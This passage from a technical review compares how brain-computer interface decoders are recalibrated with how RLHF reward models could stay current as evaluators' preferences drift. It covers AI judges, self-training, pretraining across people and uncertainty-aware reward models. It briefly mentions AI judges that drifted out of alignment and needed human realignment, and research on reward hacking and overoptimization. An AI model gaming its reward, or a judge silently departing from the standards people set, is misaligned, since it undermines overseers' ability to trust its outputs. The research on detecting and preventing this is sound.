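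Most of CORP's success came from the language model. When the network trained on its own output without the language model's corrections, it got 19.2% of letters wrong, compared with 4.8% for the full method. Removing the stored sentences raised the letter error only to 6.4%, and removing the artificial noise only to 5.9%.

CORP depends on a decoder that is still mostly right. Without recalibration, the decoder and language model together got about three in four words correct, which usually gave enough context to correct the rest. When Fan and colleagues deliberately put more wrong letters into the training sentences, the recalibrated network's error also rose, but more slowly than the error in the labels.

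The approach also worked on recordings of attempted speech from another participant, who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes paralysis. Feghhi, Kaasyap and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding*, updated only the decoder's input layer, taking one training step per sentence on 64 copies of the recording with different stretches blanked out. On five later days of recordings, the decoder got between 23% and 24% of words wrong with these updates, while its error rate rose from 24% to 32% without them. In a harder test with less training data and eight later days, the error rate stayed between 27% and 31% with updates and reached 65% without them. The tests were offline, so the participant never used the adapted decoder.

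### Inferring the target from the cursor's path

Retrospective target inference (RTI) uses a person's selections to label their earlier cursor movements. When the user selects something, RTI treats the selection as the target and labels each moment in the preceding seconds with the direction from the cursor to that point. The decoder then trains on those labels. RTI cannot use periods without selections, such as when the user hovers over a menu, and it gives every inferred target equal weight.

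Wilson and colleagues designed probabilistic retrospective inference of targets (PRI-T) to use the whole path of the cursor. It uses a hidden Markov model to infer the sequence of targets (the hidden states) from the cursor's position and velocity (the noisy observations).

The model divides the screen into a grid of 20 × 20 possible targets. From one 20-millisecond step to the next, it assumes that the target stays the same with probability 0.999 and otherwise jumps to any of the other 399 squares with equal probability. It also assumes that the cursor usually moves roughly towards the target. If θ is the angle between the cursor's movement and the direction to a possible target, then the probability of that movement is proportional to

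e^(κ·cos θ),

where κ measures how accurate the cursor's direction is. If κ were 2, a movement straight towards the target would be about seven times as likely as one at right angles to it. The model lowers κ near the target, where a small change in position causes a large change in angle. Evidence from successive steps multiplies, so even a wobbly path soon rules out most of the screen.

A standard algorithm then finds the most probable sequence of targets, and another calculates how probable each target is at every moment. PRI-T squares the highest of these probabilities to get a weight, w. A moment at which the model is 90% sure of the target has a weight of 0.81, and one at which it is 30% sure has a weight of 0.09. Finally, the researchers refit the decoder by minimizing the sum of

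w·‖ŷ − Dx‖²,

which is the ordinary fitting procedure with the inferred direction ŷ in place of the known one.

The weights improved results on T5's recordings but worsened them for T11, a second participant, whose data came from everyday computer use. A model's confidence is useful only if it is higher when the model is right, and whether that holds can vary between people and tasks.

### Why many small updates work better than one large one

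Wilson and colleagues first tested the methods on pairs of T5's sessions. They fitted a decoder on the earlier session, recalibrated it on the later one and compared it with a decoder fitted to true labels. On 239 pairs in which the old decoder still worked tolerably after they updated the average firing rates, alignment and PRI-T each reached around 90% of the performance achieved with true labels. Averaging the two methods' outputs raised this to 96%. Every method failed when the tuning had rotated by 90° or more, as it often had between distant sessions.

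They reasoned that drift over months might be manageable as a series of small steps. They tested this with a simulated user whose signals drifted at about T5's rate. After 60 days, a decoder that had never been updated took 9.6 seconds per target, close to the 10-second limit, while one refitted with true labels took 1.5 seconds. The table shows the results for the methods that don't need labels.

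| Method | One update after 60 days | An update every day |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution alignment | 8.6 seconds | about 3 seconds |
| RTI | 8.4 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| PRI-T | 7.9 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

With daily updates, PRI-T worked as well as recalibrating with true labels. Aligning daily worked much better than aligning once, but the cursor was still uncontrollable in some sessions.

Daily alignment uses a rotation to map each day's recordings onto the previous day's, then combines these rotations to get back to the original decoder. Each rotation is slightly wrong, and later recordings don't reveal the earlier mistakes. If each were off by an independent error of about 5°, the combined error after 60 days would typically be about 39°. To test this explanation, Wilson and colleagues let errors build up until decoders were at least 70° off, then applied each method for five more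 days. Alignment with plenty of data at best avoided adding new errors, while RTI and PRI-T removed most of the old ones.

PRI-T could repair a decoder this bad in the simulation, although it had failed on recordings of T5 with comparable changes in tuning. Wilson and colleagues suggest this is because a live user steers back when the cursor veers off, so the path eventually leads to the target even if the decoder misreads many of the movements along the way. In the old recordings, T5 was responding to a different decoder's cursor, so he couldn't correct the new decoder's mistakes, and its output was a much poorer guide to where he wanted to go.

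The researchers made the simulated drift steady from day to day, which favours small updates. They did so because they expect future implants with more electrodes to behave that way. A sudden change, or a few weeks without using the device, would bring back the problem of a large gap.

### A month of real use

T5 then tried PRI-T for a month, with each session alternating between PRI-T, alignment and a fixed decoder with updated averages. PRI-T gave the fastest control overall, and its lead was largest when his tuning had changed most from the start. Alignment was erratic and on day 12 did no better than the fixed decoder. In separate tests during the second week, in which he did not control the cursor, the correlation between decoder output and intended direction was 0.14 higher for PRI-T than for alignment. By day 28 the two were similar in these tests, probably because his neural activity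 had partly returned to its earlier pattern.

T5 was moving to random targets, which is simpler than ordinary computer use. The evidence from everyday tasks comes from recordings of T11 typing emails, browsing the web and reading an e-book. With less than about 20 minutes of such data, decoders trained on PRI-T's labels generally did better than those trained on RTI's. More data narrowed the gap to decoders trained on true labels but did not close it.

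The case is therefore strong for decoders whose task has a lot of structure, though the long trials involved one man. It is much harder to make the case for reward models.

### What could take the language model's place

Interruption matters less for evaluators, because they are usually paid to label and nobody loses the use of a computer while they do it. But expert judgments are expensive and slow to collect, so a free substitute would still be valuable.

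CORP's language model was a good substitute for new labels because English stayed the same while T5's brain activity changed. Also, most strings of letters are not English, so many of the decoder's mistakes were recognizable. Mistakes in preference labels are harder to spot because "A is better" and "B is better" are equally plausible answers. If a label no longer reflects what an evaluator wants, nothing in the label shows it.

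The option that takes the fewest resources is self-training, in which a reward model labels new pairs of replies and then trains on its own labels. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes a model that does this over several rounds. Mistakes in one round can spread to the next, so the method discards low-confidence labels. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) gives a theoretical basis for a related method by showing that a cutoff on the reward score can sort good replies from bad ones if the model already separates the two by a wide enough margin.

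That condition fails when evaluators change their priorities, as with the evaluators who swapped the weights they gave to accuracy and brevity. Suppose one reply scores three points higher than another on accuracy and three points lower on brevity. The old reward model predicts that these evaluators will choose it 82% of the time, but after the swap they choose it 18% of the time. A filter that keeps only confident labels would keep the model's label for this pair, and training on that label would increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

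Self-training can extract more from the real labels, but it can't add information about what evaluators want now. The closest equivalent among decoders, CORP without its language model, got 19.2% of letters wrong. *PerSPL* (2026), a method for reward models adapted to individual users, limits this problem by refitting its confidence estimates only on each user's real labels. Those estimates are only as current as those labels, so the user still has to provide some new labels.

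### AI judges as a source of labels

A more promising option is an AI judge, a separate language model that reads both replies and chooses one. Like CORP's language model, it brings in knowledge that the model being trained lacks. Developers can also tell it what to look for. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the judges received nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled pairs as examples.

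On everyday questions, such judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) asked volunteers which of two answers to posts from an engineering forum was more helpful. The volunteers agreed with each other 69% of the time on average, and the AI judge agreed with them between 62% and 78% of the time.

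Combining AI labels with a few human ones can work better still. *RLTHF* (2025) compared language models trained on different labels by how often their replies won against a baseline. On a dataset of conversations, AI labels gave a win rate of 49.2% and human labels 55.7%. On summaries, the rates were 59.2% and 60.2%. When people labelled a deliberately chosen 6–7% of the pairs and a reward model relabelled the rest, win rates were higher than with either AI labels or full human labelling. But both datasets were fixed, so the experiment did not test what happens when evaluators change.

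High accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee useful labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that a Skywork reward model scored higher than an AI judge on a standard benchmark. But when the researchers used the reward model's scores as labels in early experiments, the language models they trained got significantly worse, so they chose the judge.

AI judges are weakest on the judgments that cost the most to have humans label. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals. Pairs of researchers discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated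 77% for other researchers. Most of the models tested did no better than chance.

People found this test hard too. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time. With 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Still, a judge at this level would be a poor source of pseudo-labels. If its mistakes were random, about seven labels that are right 60% of the time would provide as much information as one that is right 77% of the time.

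Some of the mistakes are systematic, so more labels wouldn't remove them. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, models also gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Examples of researchers' past choices helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked rather than what makes a proposal good.

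### Why a fixed judge would undo real changes

If an AI judge became as accurate as a person, it would be very useful against policy shift. Its fixed standards would provide a stable reference for correcting a model that had fallen behind, as English did for CORP.

A judge's fixed standards become a problem when the evaluators change. If T5 had started writing in Spanish, an English language model would have turned his sentences into English, and CORP would have trained the decoder to produce that English. Similarly, a judge that still weighs accuracy and brevity as evaluators used to will label the more accurate reply as better, and the retrained reward model will again predict that people choose it 62% of the time, although the true rate is now 38%. Even if people supplied 7% of the labels, picked at random, the prediction would still be just over 60%.

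This correction would be welcome if the evaluators had only become tired or careless, but the judge relabels the pair the same way whatever the cause.

Judges are also biased. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models and found that bias towards particular writing styles measured between 0.10 and 0.76, while bias from the order of the replies was at most 0.04. If evaluators come to dislike a style that the judge is biased towards, its labels will train the reward model to favour that style anyway.

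Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested an AI evaluator that learned from people's ratings once and then stayed fixed. They fitted it to 63 researchers' ratings of AI-generated research ideas, then had it choose new ideas for the same people to rate, typically a few weeks later. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first ones on a scale from 0 to 10. But each researcher had also rated one unchanged idea both times, and its score had risen by 0.44. Corrected for this rise, the new ideas scored 0.16 points lower than the first ones, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points.

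Drift could account for all of the apparent progress. The relative importance that researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities did not measurably change, so the experiment doesn't show that drift made the evaluator's standards obsolete. An evaluator that had learned those priorities should still have chosen well. The evaluator may never have been much better than the one it replaced, or the study may have been too small to detect the benefit. Nearly half of the ideas were also the same in both rounds.

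A fixed judge would go wrong more clearly when judging whether a reply is good enough. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models, voters can also say that both are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3% between 2023 and 2024 for 14 pairs of models that had not changed. An AI judge fitted to the 2023 votes would have kept accepting replies that people had begun to reject. Chen and colleagues argue that a measure of current satisfaction should include such a change if users really do need more than before.

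Developers have to keep checking an AI judge against human judgments. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes AI judges in a recommendation system that gradually became misaligned as conditions changed. Human experts now review them periodically and realign them when necessary. Li notes that a provider can also update a judge's underlying model without notice. A reward model trained on the updated judge's labels would then learn a new standard that no evaluator had chosen.

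### Evaluators don't steer back

PRI-T could repair a badly wrong decoder because the user kept steering the cursor back. Evaluators don't see the reward model's errors in this way while they label. If the model still gives more weight to accuracy than brevity after an evaluator's preference has changed, nothing on the screen shows the mismatch, so the evaluator has no reason to correct it. The policy may in time produce replies that are too long for the evaluator, but developers will find this out only if someone judges those replies.

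Developers could deliberately build a loop like the one in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), which describes a home speech BCI that shows the user each decoded sentence. The user confirms correct sentences by eye movement, and the decoder then trains on them. This takes the user much less effort than a separate session, but it works only if the confirmations are reliable. An evaluator could similarly see which reply the reward model predicts they will prefer, and accept or correct the prediction. However, people can easily accept a suggestion without much thought, which would confirm the old standard. If they do think about it, they are giving a new label, so the loop would not avoid the need for new labels.

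## The case for training on many people and periods at the start

The methods described so far repair a model after the person has changed. Developers could instead prepare for change before anyone uses the model, by training it on data collected from many people over many months. A model fitted to one person's data from one week can't distinguish what is permanent from what happened to be true that week. With more varied data, it can learn to rely on patterns that hold across people and over time.

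The ambitious claim is that a model trained on many people and periods never needs refitting. A more modest claim is that people differ in a limited number of ways, so a model that has learned those ways should need only a few examples to adapt to a new person, or to someone who has changed.

### Decoders that worked unchanged for months

In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual*, Luo, Angrick and colleagues (2023) tested a fixed decoder on a 61-year-old man with ALS who could still speak, though not clearly. He moved through a menu by saying six commands, such as "up" and "enter," while electrodes on the surface of his brain recorded its activity (electrocorticography, or ECoG). A neural network learned the commands from 143 minutes of recordings made over 11 days.

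Testing began more than two months after the last training recording and lasted three months. The researchers changed nothing in the decoder, not even its baselines, whereas T5's decoders needed baseline updates within days. Median accuracy was 90.59%, compared with about 16% for guessing, and did not measurably decline.

*Stable long-term BCI-enabled communication in ALS and locked-in syndrome* (Milekovic, Sarma and colleagues, 2018) reports similar success with electrodes inside the cortex. The researchers decoded local field potentials, the combined electrical activity around each electrode, instead of the impulses of individual neurons. One paralysed participant typed with an unchanged decoder for 76 days and another for 138 days.

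Varied training data probably wasn't the main reason for these results. Luo and colleagues had only 11 days of data from one man, and they credit the steadiness of the signal. Ouyang, Walmsley and colleagues (2026), in *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*, followed the same implant for 25 months and compared two decoders on recordings of 12 spoken syllables. The first, trained on months 1 to 6 while the signals were still growing stronger, got 55.7% of later syllables right and lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy a year. The second, trained on months 7 to 11 after the signals had settled, got 65.9% right and didn't measurably decline over the following 14 months.

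The first decoder's training data included more change than the second's, but its performance held up less well over time. Those changes came from a recent implant settling in, so training on them did little to prepare the decoder for the following year.

### Why coarser signals last longer

Surface electrode recordings and local field potentials both combine the activity of many neurons. Suppose an electrode sums the firing rates of 100 neurons that follow the tuning model used earlier. If one neuron dies or moves out of range, the total changes by about 1%, whereas an electrode that follows a single neuron would lose its signal completely.

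The same summing removes detail about direction. If two neurons prefer opposite directions, their cosine terms cancel and the total is 2b whichever direction the person intends. With 100 neurons whose preferred directions are random, the directional part of the total is typically a tenth as large, relative to baseline, as it is for one neuron. The electrode still detects that the person is trying to move, but its signal contains much less information about the direction.

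Real neurons are not arranged at random, so the loss can be smaller. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago, reports that in its experiments field potentials controlled a cursor almost as accurately as individual neurons did, and did so for over a year without recalibration.

The stable systems have been slow, however. Milekovic and colleagues' two participants typed 3.07 and 6.88 correct characters a minute, so a 50-character message would take them about 16 and 7 minutes. *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch-scan spelling* reports 10.2 characters a minute with a decoder that detected a single "click" from the same implant that Luo and colleagues used. That decoder stayed fixed for 90 days, until a drop in signal power interrupted the test. By contrast, *Long-term independent use of an intracortical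 brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS who used electrodes inside the cortex to speak more than 183,000 sentences at home in 19 months.

The nearest equivalent for a reward model is the average judgment of a large panel of evaluators. Replacing one evaluator in a hundred hardly changes the average, but the average doesn't show what any particular evaluator wants, and it still changes if everyone's standards change together.

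### Aligning one movement at a time

Decoders that need finer detail have to deal with unstable neurons. Distribution alignment without labels can settle on the wrong rotation. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) remove this ambiguity in *Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces* by labelling each trial with the target the animal was aiming for.

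They first train a network on one session. The network compresses the recordings into a small set of shared signals, which it must use to reproduce the neural activity and predict the movement. Without the requirement to predict movement, R² on one monkey's session fell from 0.909 to 0.314.

For a new session, they freeze the shared part of the network and the movement decoder. They retrain only the layers that connect the network to the electrodes, so that the new activity for each target lands where the old activity for that target did. If S is the set of old points for one target and N the set of new ones, training reduces

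k(S, S) + k(N, N) − 2k(S, N),

where k is the average similarity between a point from one set and a point from the other. The expression is zero when the two sets coincide and grows as they move apart. Training adds it up over all the targets, so a rotation that puts "up" where "up and to the right" used to be no longer counts as a match.

Across seven sets of monkey recordings, the new method gave an average R² of 0.476 on other days, compared with 0.265 for a decoder left unchanged. Aligning all the activity at once, without target labels, gave 0.257, no better than leaving the decoder unchanged. The Procrustes method from the previous section did worse than predicting the average in 53% of tests, compared with 7% for the new method. But the new method's results varied widely, from an R² of 0.85 for one monkey to 0.09 for another.

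Zhao and colleagues also transferred decoders from one monkey to another. The average R² was 0.218, too low for good control, but the other methods failed almost completely.

Each new session still needs labels. The researchers used 20% of its trials for alignment, about 40 trials in most datasets, and another 20% for validation. The labels give only the target, not the hand's path, so they are easy to collect in an experiment with fixed targets. Someone browsing the web produces no such labels, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that future systems will have to infer them.

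### What other people's recordings can teach a decoder

*A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of pretraining for decoders that use recordings from inside the cortex. The researchers trained a network on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans, then fine-tuned it on eight new datasets. It did better than networks trained from scratch only when the new dataset contained less than about 1.5 hours of recordings.

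They also tested whether more recordings would help a network that had 1.5 hours from the target monkey, whose brain activity they wanted to decode. Adding 200 hours from more than ten other monkeys did not improve the network, while adding 200 hours from the target monkey improved it slightly.

Ye and colleagues explain the limit with an imaginary recording of two neurons, one that fires for leftward movement and one that fires for rightward movement. No amount of data from other brains will show which is which. That information has to come from the new person, and collecting it takes more than a moment because neurons fire noisily.

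Pretraining on more earlier days from the same source also helps, but modestly. *NeuroLens* (2026) tested a network on 14 later days of recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, which studies mice. Increasing the pretraining data from 5 days to 39 raised R² for movement from 0.32 to 0.35 and accuracy in decoding the animal's choices from 70% to 78%. The network still needed labels for 20% of the data from each new day.

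*Cross-subject decoding of human neural data for speech Brain Computer Interfaces* describes a speech decoder trained jointly on recordings from two large datasets. The decoder did at least as well as decoders trained on one person, and it can adapt to someone new by fitting only a linear transformation of the inputs. It still needs a separate transformation for each day, so daily refitting is reduced but not eliminated.

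The best example of a decoder that needs no calibration for a new user is a wristband that reads muscle signals rather than brain signals. Kaifosh and Reardon (2025), in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, trained models on wrist signals from thousands of people, and test users wrote by hand with them at 20.9 words a minute. Meta Reality Labs' *Demo* describes the wristband as working "across a broad population without per-person calibration." This shows that training on enough different people can replace personal calibration when their signals are sufficiently alike. Brain implants do not have thousands of users, and their electrodes record different neurons in each person.

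Pretraining can also worsen an individual's results. *MEG-to-MEG Transfer Learning and Cross-Task Speech/Silence Detection with Limited Data* (2026) used magnetic recordings from outside the head to detect when people were speaking. Pretraining improved results for 16 of 18 people, but one person's F1 score, which penalizes both missed speech and false alarms, fell by 13.3%.

### Placing a new evaluator among earlier ones

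Reward models should be easier than decoders to share across people. An electrode in one brain has no exact counterpart in another, but the length of a reply is the same for every reader. Evaluators differ mainly in how much weight they give to qualities the model can already recognize. This is an inference from how the two models work, and no experiment has compared them on this point.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) applies the idea to interface designs. Its method represents a new user as a mixture of earlier users, all weighted equally at first. After each answer, it shifts weight towards the earlier users who would probably have given the same answer. It also chooses the questions that should reduce its uncertainty the most.

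The choice of question affects how many answers the model needs to identify a newcomer's group. In the accuracy and brevity example, suppose half of the earlier evaluators weighted accuracy at 1.0 and brevity at 0.5, and the other half did the reverse. If one reply is a point better on accuracy and a point worse on brevity, the first group picks it 62% of the time and the second 38%. Five choices in a row of the more accurate reply would raise the model's probability that a newcomer belongs to the first group to 92%. If the replies differ by three points on each quality, the groups pick the more accurate one 82% and 18% of the time, and two such choices raise that probability to 95%.

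Experiments on text usually allow more than two answers from each new person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains a reward model to adapt quickly, allows 50 comparisons from each new evaluator of summaries. A variety of evaluators is harder to find. Only 40 people in the summary dataset had labelled at least 50 pairs, which left 20 to train on and 20 to serve as newcomers.

*PersRM-R1* (2025) reports 93.8% and 94.6% accuracy on two datasets for a model that sees a few examples from a person, compared with 67.8% and 69.2% for one general reward model. Both datasets are collections of texts by known authors, so they probably test whether a model can recognize someone's style more than whether it can predict their judgments.

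A person's own writing may be informative enough to replace comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that, in writing personalized explanations of recommendations, a ranker with only a profile of each user and no preference labels matched a strong method that learned from each user's comparisons. The best method with labels scored only about 0.005 higher on a measure of overlap with a reference text, though overlap in wording is a narrow test of what someone prefers.

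### Inferring preferences without retraining

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that receives a person's past comparisons as part of its input. To adapt the model to someone new, developers change the examples and leave the network alone. In the simplified network that they analyse, the calculation has four steps:

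1. For each past comparison, subtract the rejected reply's features (its accuracy, brevity and so on) from the chosen reply's.
2. Average these differences.
3. Multiply the average by a fixed matrix, learned from earlier people, to estimate the new person's weights.
4. Use those weights to predict the next choice.

The third step causes a problem because the average difference understates strong preferences the most. Suppose someone gives accuracy a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 1.5, and compares replies that differ by one point on a single criterion. They pick the more accurate reply 98% of the time, so the average difference is 0.98 − 0.02, or 0.96. They pick the briefer reply 82% of the time, so it is 0.82 − 0.18, or 0.64. The average can't exceed 1, however much they care about a criterion.

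If the earlier people had weights near 1, their averages were about 0.46, and the network learned to multiply averages by about 2.2. It therefore estimates the new person's weights as 2.1 and 1.4. When one reply is one point better on accuracy and two points worse on brevity than another, the person prefers it 73% of the time, but the network predicts 34%. More comparisons would make the averages more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

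Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to unseen people from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible," even for more expressive networks. Their proof doesn't support so broad a claim, because it covers only a network with this fixed multiplication. Under the Bradley-Terry model, choice rates of 98% and 82% correspond to exactly one pair of weights, and a separate model fitted to enough of the person's comparisons would find those weights. This is difficult in practice because strong preferences produce nearly identical choices. Weights of 4 and 5 give rates of 98.2% and 99.3%, and telling them apart takes hundreds of comparisons.

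### How response time helps

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sun and colleagues represent this with a standard model from psychology, in which evidence builds up at a rate equal to the margin between the two replies, plus random noise, until it reaches a threshold for one of them. If a choice of one reply counts as +1 and of the other as −1, then

margin = ½ · (average choice) / (average response time).

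The person in the example takes an average of 0.12 of the model's time units to choose between replies that differ in accuracy, and 0.21 to choose between replies that differ in brevity. Dividing 0.96 by twice 0.12 gives 4, and dividing 0.64 by twice 0.21 gives 1.5, so the formula recovers both weights. Someone with a weight of 5 would make almost the same choices as someone with a weight of 4, but about 18% faster.

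In simulations, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small language model, on people whose preferences lay outside the range in the training data. Using response times raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5%. For people similar to those in training, using response times lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 90.5%.

They also used real choices between pairs of foods by 42 people. The table shows accuracy for people held out of training.

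| Examples from the new people | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The improvement is real but starts from a low level. The task was also unusually favourable because participants had already rated every food and the model received those ratings as features. The theory also assumes that researchers average the choices and times of many people with the same preferences before dividing one by the other.

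Response times would be harder to use for long replies, because evaluators spend most of the time reading. An evaluator who rushes would also seem to have very strong preferences. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be difficult to measure reliably and suggest looking for other signals of how strongly people feel.

### Changes that other people don't show in advance

Training on a variety of people can prepare a model for some changes over time. For example, evaluators might swap the weights they give to accuracy and brevity. If some people in the training data already had the new weights, the model only has to reassign those evaluators from one known group to the other, and two well-chosen answers could be enough to do that.

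However, the model must stop using their old answers. If its input still contains ten equally informative answers from before the swap, ten new ones only cancel them out, leaving the model completely uncertain. Adapting from examples takes little compute, but someone still has to supply recent examples and decide which old ones to drop.

The problem is harder when everyone's standards shift beyond those in the training data. Voters on Chatbot Arena became more likely to reject both replies from models that hadn't changed, and even a wider sample of voters from 2023 might not have captured the standards of 2024. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, GPT-2's performance fell by 23 percentage points outside the familiar range when it had no response times.

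Training Meta's reward models on several periods didn't fully prepare them for the next one either. Labels from October and November helped only a little with December's comparisons, and most of the improvement came from December's labels.

*Low-Density sEMG Four-Finger Recalibration with Limited Calibration Data* notes that muscle-signal classifiers fitted to one user may still get worse in that user's later sessions. Differences between people and changes within a person are separate sources of error, so a dataset can cover one thoroughly and miss the other.

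### Averaging away the person

Fitting a single reward function to many people's comparisons also collapses their different preferences into a generic one, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) explains. This average can be wrong for everyone, as it can when labels from before and after a change of priorities are combined. Adding more people makes the average more precise but doesn't correct the error.

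Larger models don't reliably fix this; a model of any size needs some information about the person. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, general models scored between 48.5% and 75%. One with 20 billion parameters did worse in every category than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

The same holds for brain signals. *Neurophysiological screening of individual variability for robust decoding in c-VEP-based BCI* found that EEG decoders worked better with preprocessing set for each participant than with preprocessing estimated from several people together. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review of speech implants, concludes that some adaptation to each user will probably remain necessary.

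When a pooled model fails on a new person, the failure alone doesn't show why. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) cites a benchmark in which every pretrained model was at chance on people it hadn't seen. Those people might share patterns that pooling had blurred, in which case training on a few compatible people could work, or they might share nothing, in which case no alignment would help. Researchers can find out by testing, for each pair of people, whether a decoder trained on one works on the other. Before pooling evaluators' labels, developers could similarly check how well a model of one evaluator predicts each of the others.

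## The case for measuring uncertainty and acting on it

Even with new labels, recalibration and varied training data, there are periods when a reward model is out of date and nobody has noticed. During these periods, an ordinary reward model's scores look as trustworthy as before. Developers can't always prevent this, but they can build a model that gives each reply both a score and an estimate of how reliable that score is. Training can then give less weight to scores with low estimated reliability.

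The argument depends on calibration. *SWE-RM* (2025), which covers reward models for software engineering agents, treats a reward as the probability that an attempt succeeded. If attempts with a reward of 0.7 succeed 70% of the time, the errors in individual rewards cancel out. If those attempts succeed only 50% of the time, their rewards are 0.2 too high on average, and training reinforces them too strongly. Longer training doesn't help, because the average error keeps the same sign.

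### Three reasons to doubt a score

Suppose a reward model predicts that 60% of evaluators prefer reply A to reply B. The next evaluator's choice is uncertain partly because evaluators disagree. If 40% of them really prefer B, more data won't make an individual choice easier to predict. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty.

The 60% may also be a poor estimate because it rests on too little data. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty epistemic. With 50 comparisons, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and with 500 it is about 2. Reward models rarely learn from the same pair twice, but the same reasoning applies to pairs with similar features.

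Finally, the data may be old. Five hundred comparisons from last year show last year's rate to within a few points, but today's rate could be very different.

Most methods deal only with uncertainty that comes from disagreement between people or from lack of data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures disagreement with three simulated annotators and uncertainty from lack of data with an ensemble of models, and lowers the reward when either is high. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) focuses on disagreement and trains AI judges to predict how people's opinions divide on a pair of responses.

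Old labels can easily be mistaken for disagreement among evaluators. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reversed a growing share of their training labels. Their model's uncertainty rose until the labels were evenly split, then fell as the reversed preference became the majority. This is how a model should respond to random noise. But if the reversed labels were the newer ones, the model would show the most disagreement halfway through a change that every evaluator agreed on.

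### Ensembles, Bayesian models and score distributions

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Their scores are close together where the data settle a question and spread out where they don't, so the standard deviation of the scores serves as a measure of uncertainty. Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so developers often share one frozen language model across the ensemble and train only a small network on top of it for each member.

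*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several such methods, notes that two ensemble members can agree on every comparison and still appear to disagree widely. Comparisons determine only the differences between replies' scores, so training can leave each member's scores shifted by a different constant. To prevent this, training includes a term that keeps each member's scores centred on zero.

A Bayesian reward model keeps a range of plausible weights where an ordinary model keeps only the best set. In the simplest version, a language model turns each prompt and reply into a list of features, z, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Each comparison narrows the range of weights for the features on which the two replies differ. The uncertainty of a reply's score is

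u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z),

where H is a matrix that adds up the squares and products of the feature differences across all comparisons, plus a small constant. For a single feature, 100 comparisons between replies that differ by one point give a reply with z = 1 an uncertainty of about 0.1. Four times as many comparisons halve it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds an estimate of this kind to a finished reward model by analysing only its last layer, and uses it to choose which comparisons to put to people.

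A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each reply. The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM) that Sun, Cheng and colleagues designed gives each reply a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, s. Its prediction for a pair averages the Bradley-Terry formula over both spreads:

P(A preferred to B) = average of σ(m), where m is normally distributed with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance s(A)² + s(B)².

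If the rewards have no spread, a margin of 2 gives the higher-scoring reply an 88% chance of being preferred. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 2, that chance falls to about 73%. PURM then measures how much each reply's reward distribution overlaps with those of other replies. A large overlap means the model can't reliably rank the reply.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also predict a range, but check its width against data. They set aside a fifth of their training examples, use them to find how wide the ranges must be to contain 90% of the true ratings, and apply the same rule to new replies. This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees 90% coverage even if the model is poor, though the ranges will then be very wide. The guarantee assumes that new replies and ratings come from the same source as the examples set aside,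 so it can fail if the policy or the evaluators change.

### How a penalty changes the reward

In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three ways to turn an ensemble's scores into one reward: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If five members score a reply 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 and −0.2, the mean is 1.0 and the lowest score is −0.2. The variance is 0.5, so the third method with a multiplier of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.75.

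If all five members score a second reply 0.8, the first reply ranks higher under the mean, but the second ranks higher under the other two rules. The penalty thus steers the policy away from replies that one member rates much lower than the rest.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules follow from one formula:

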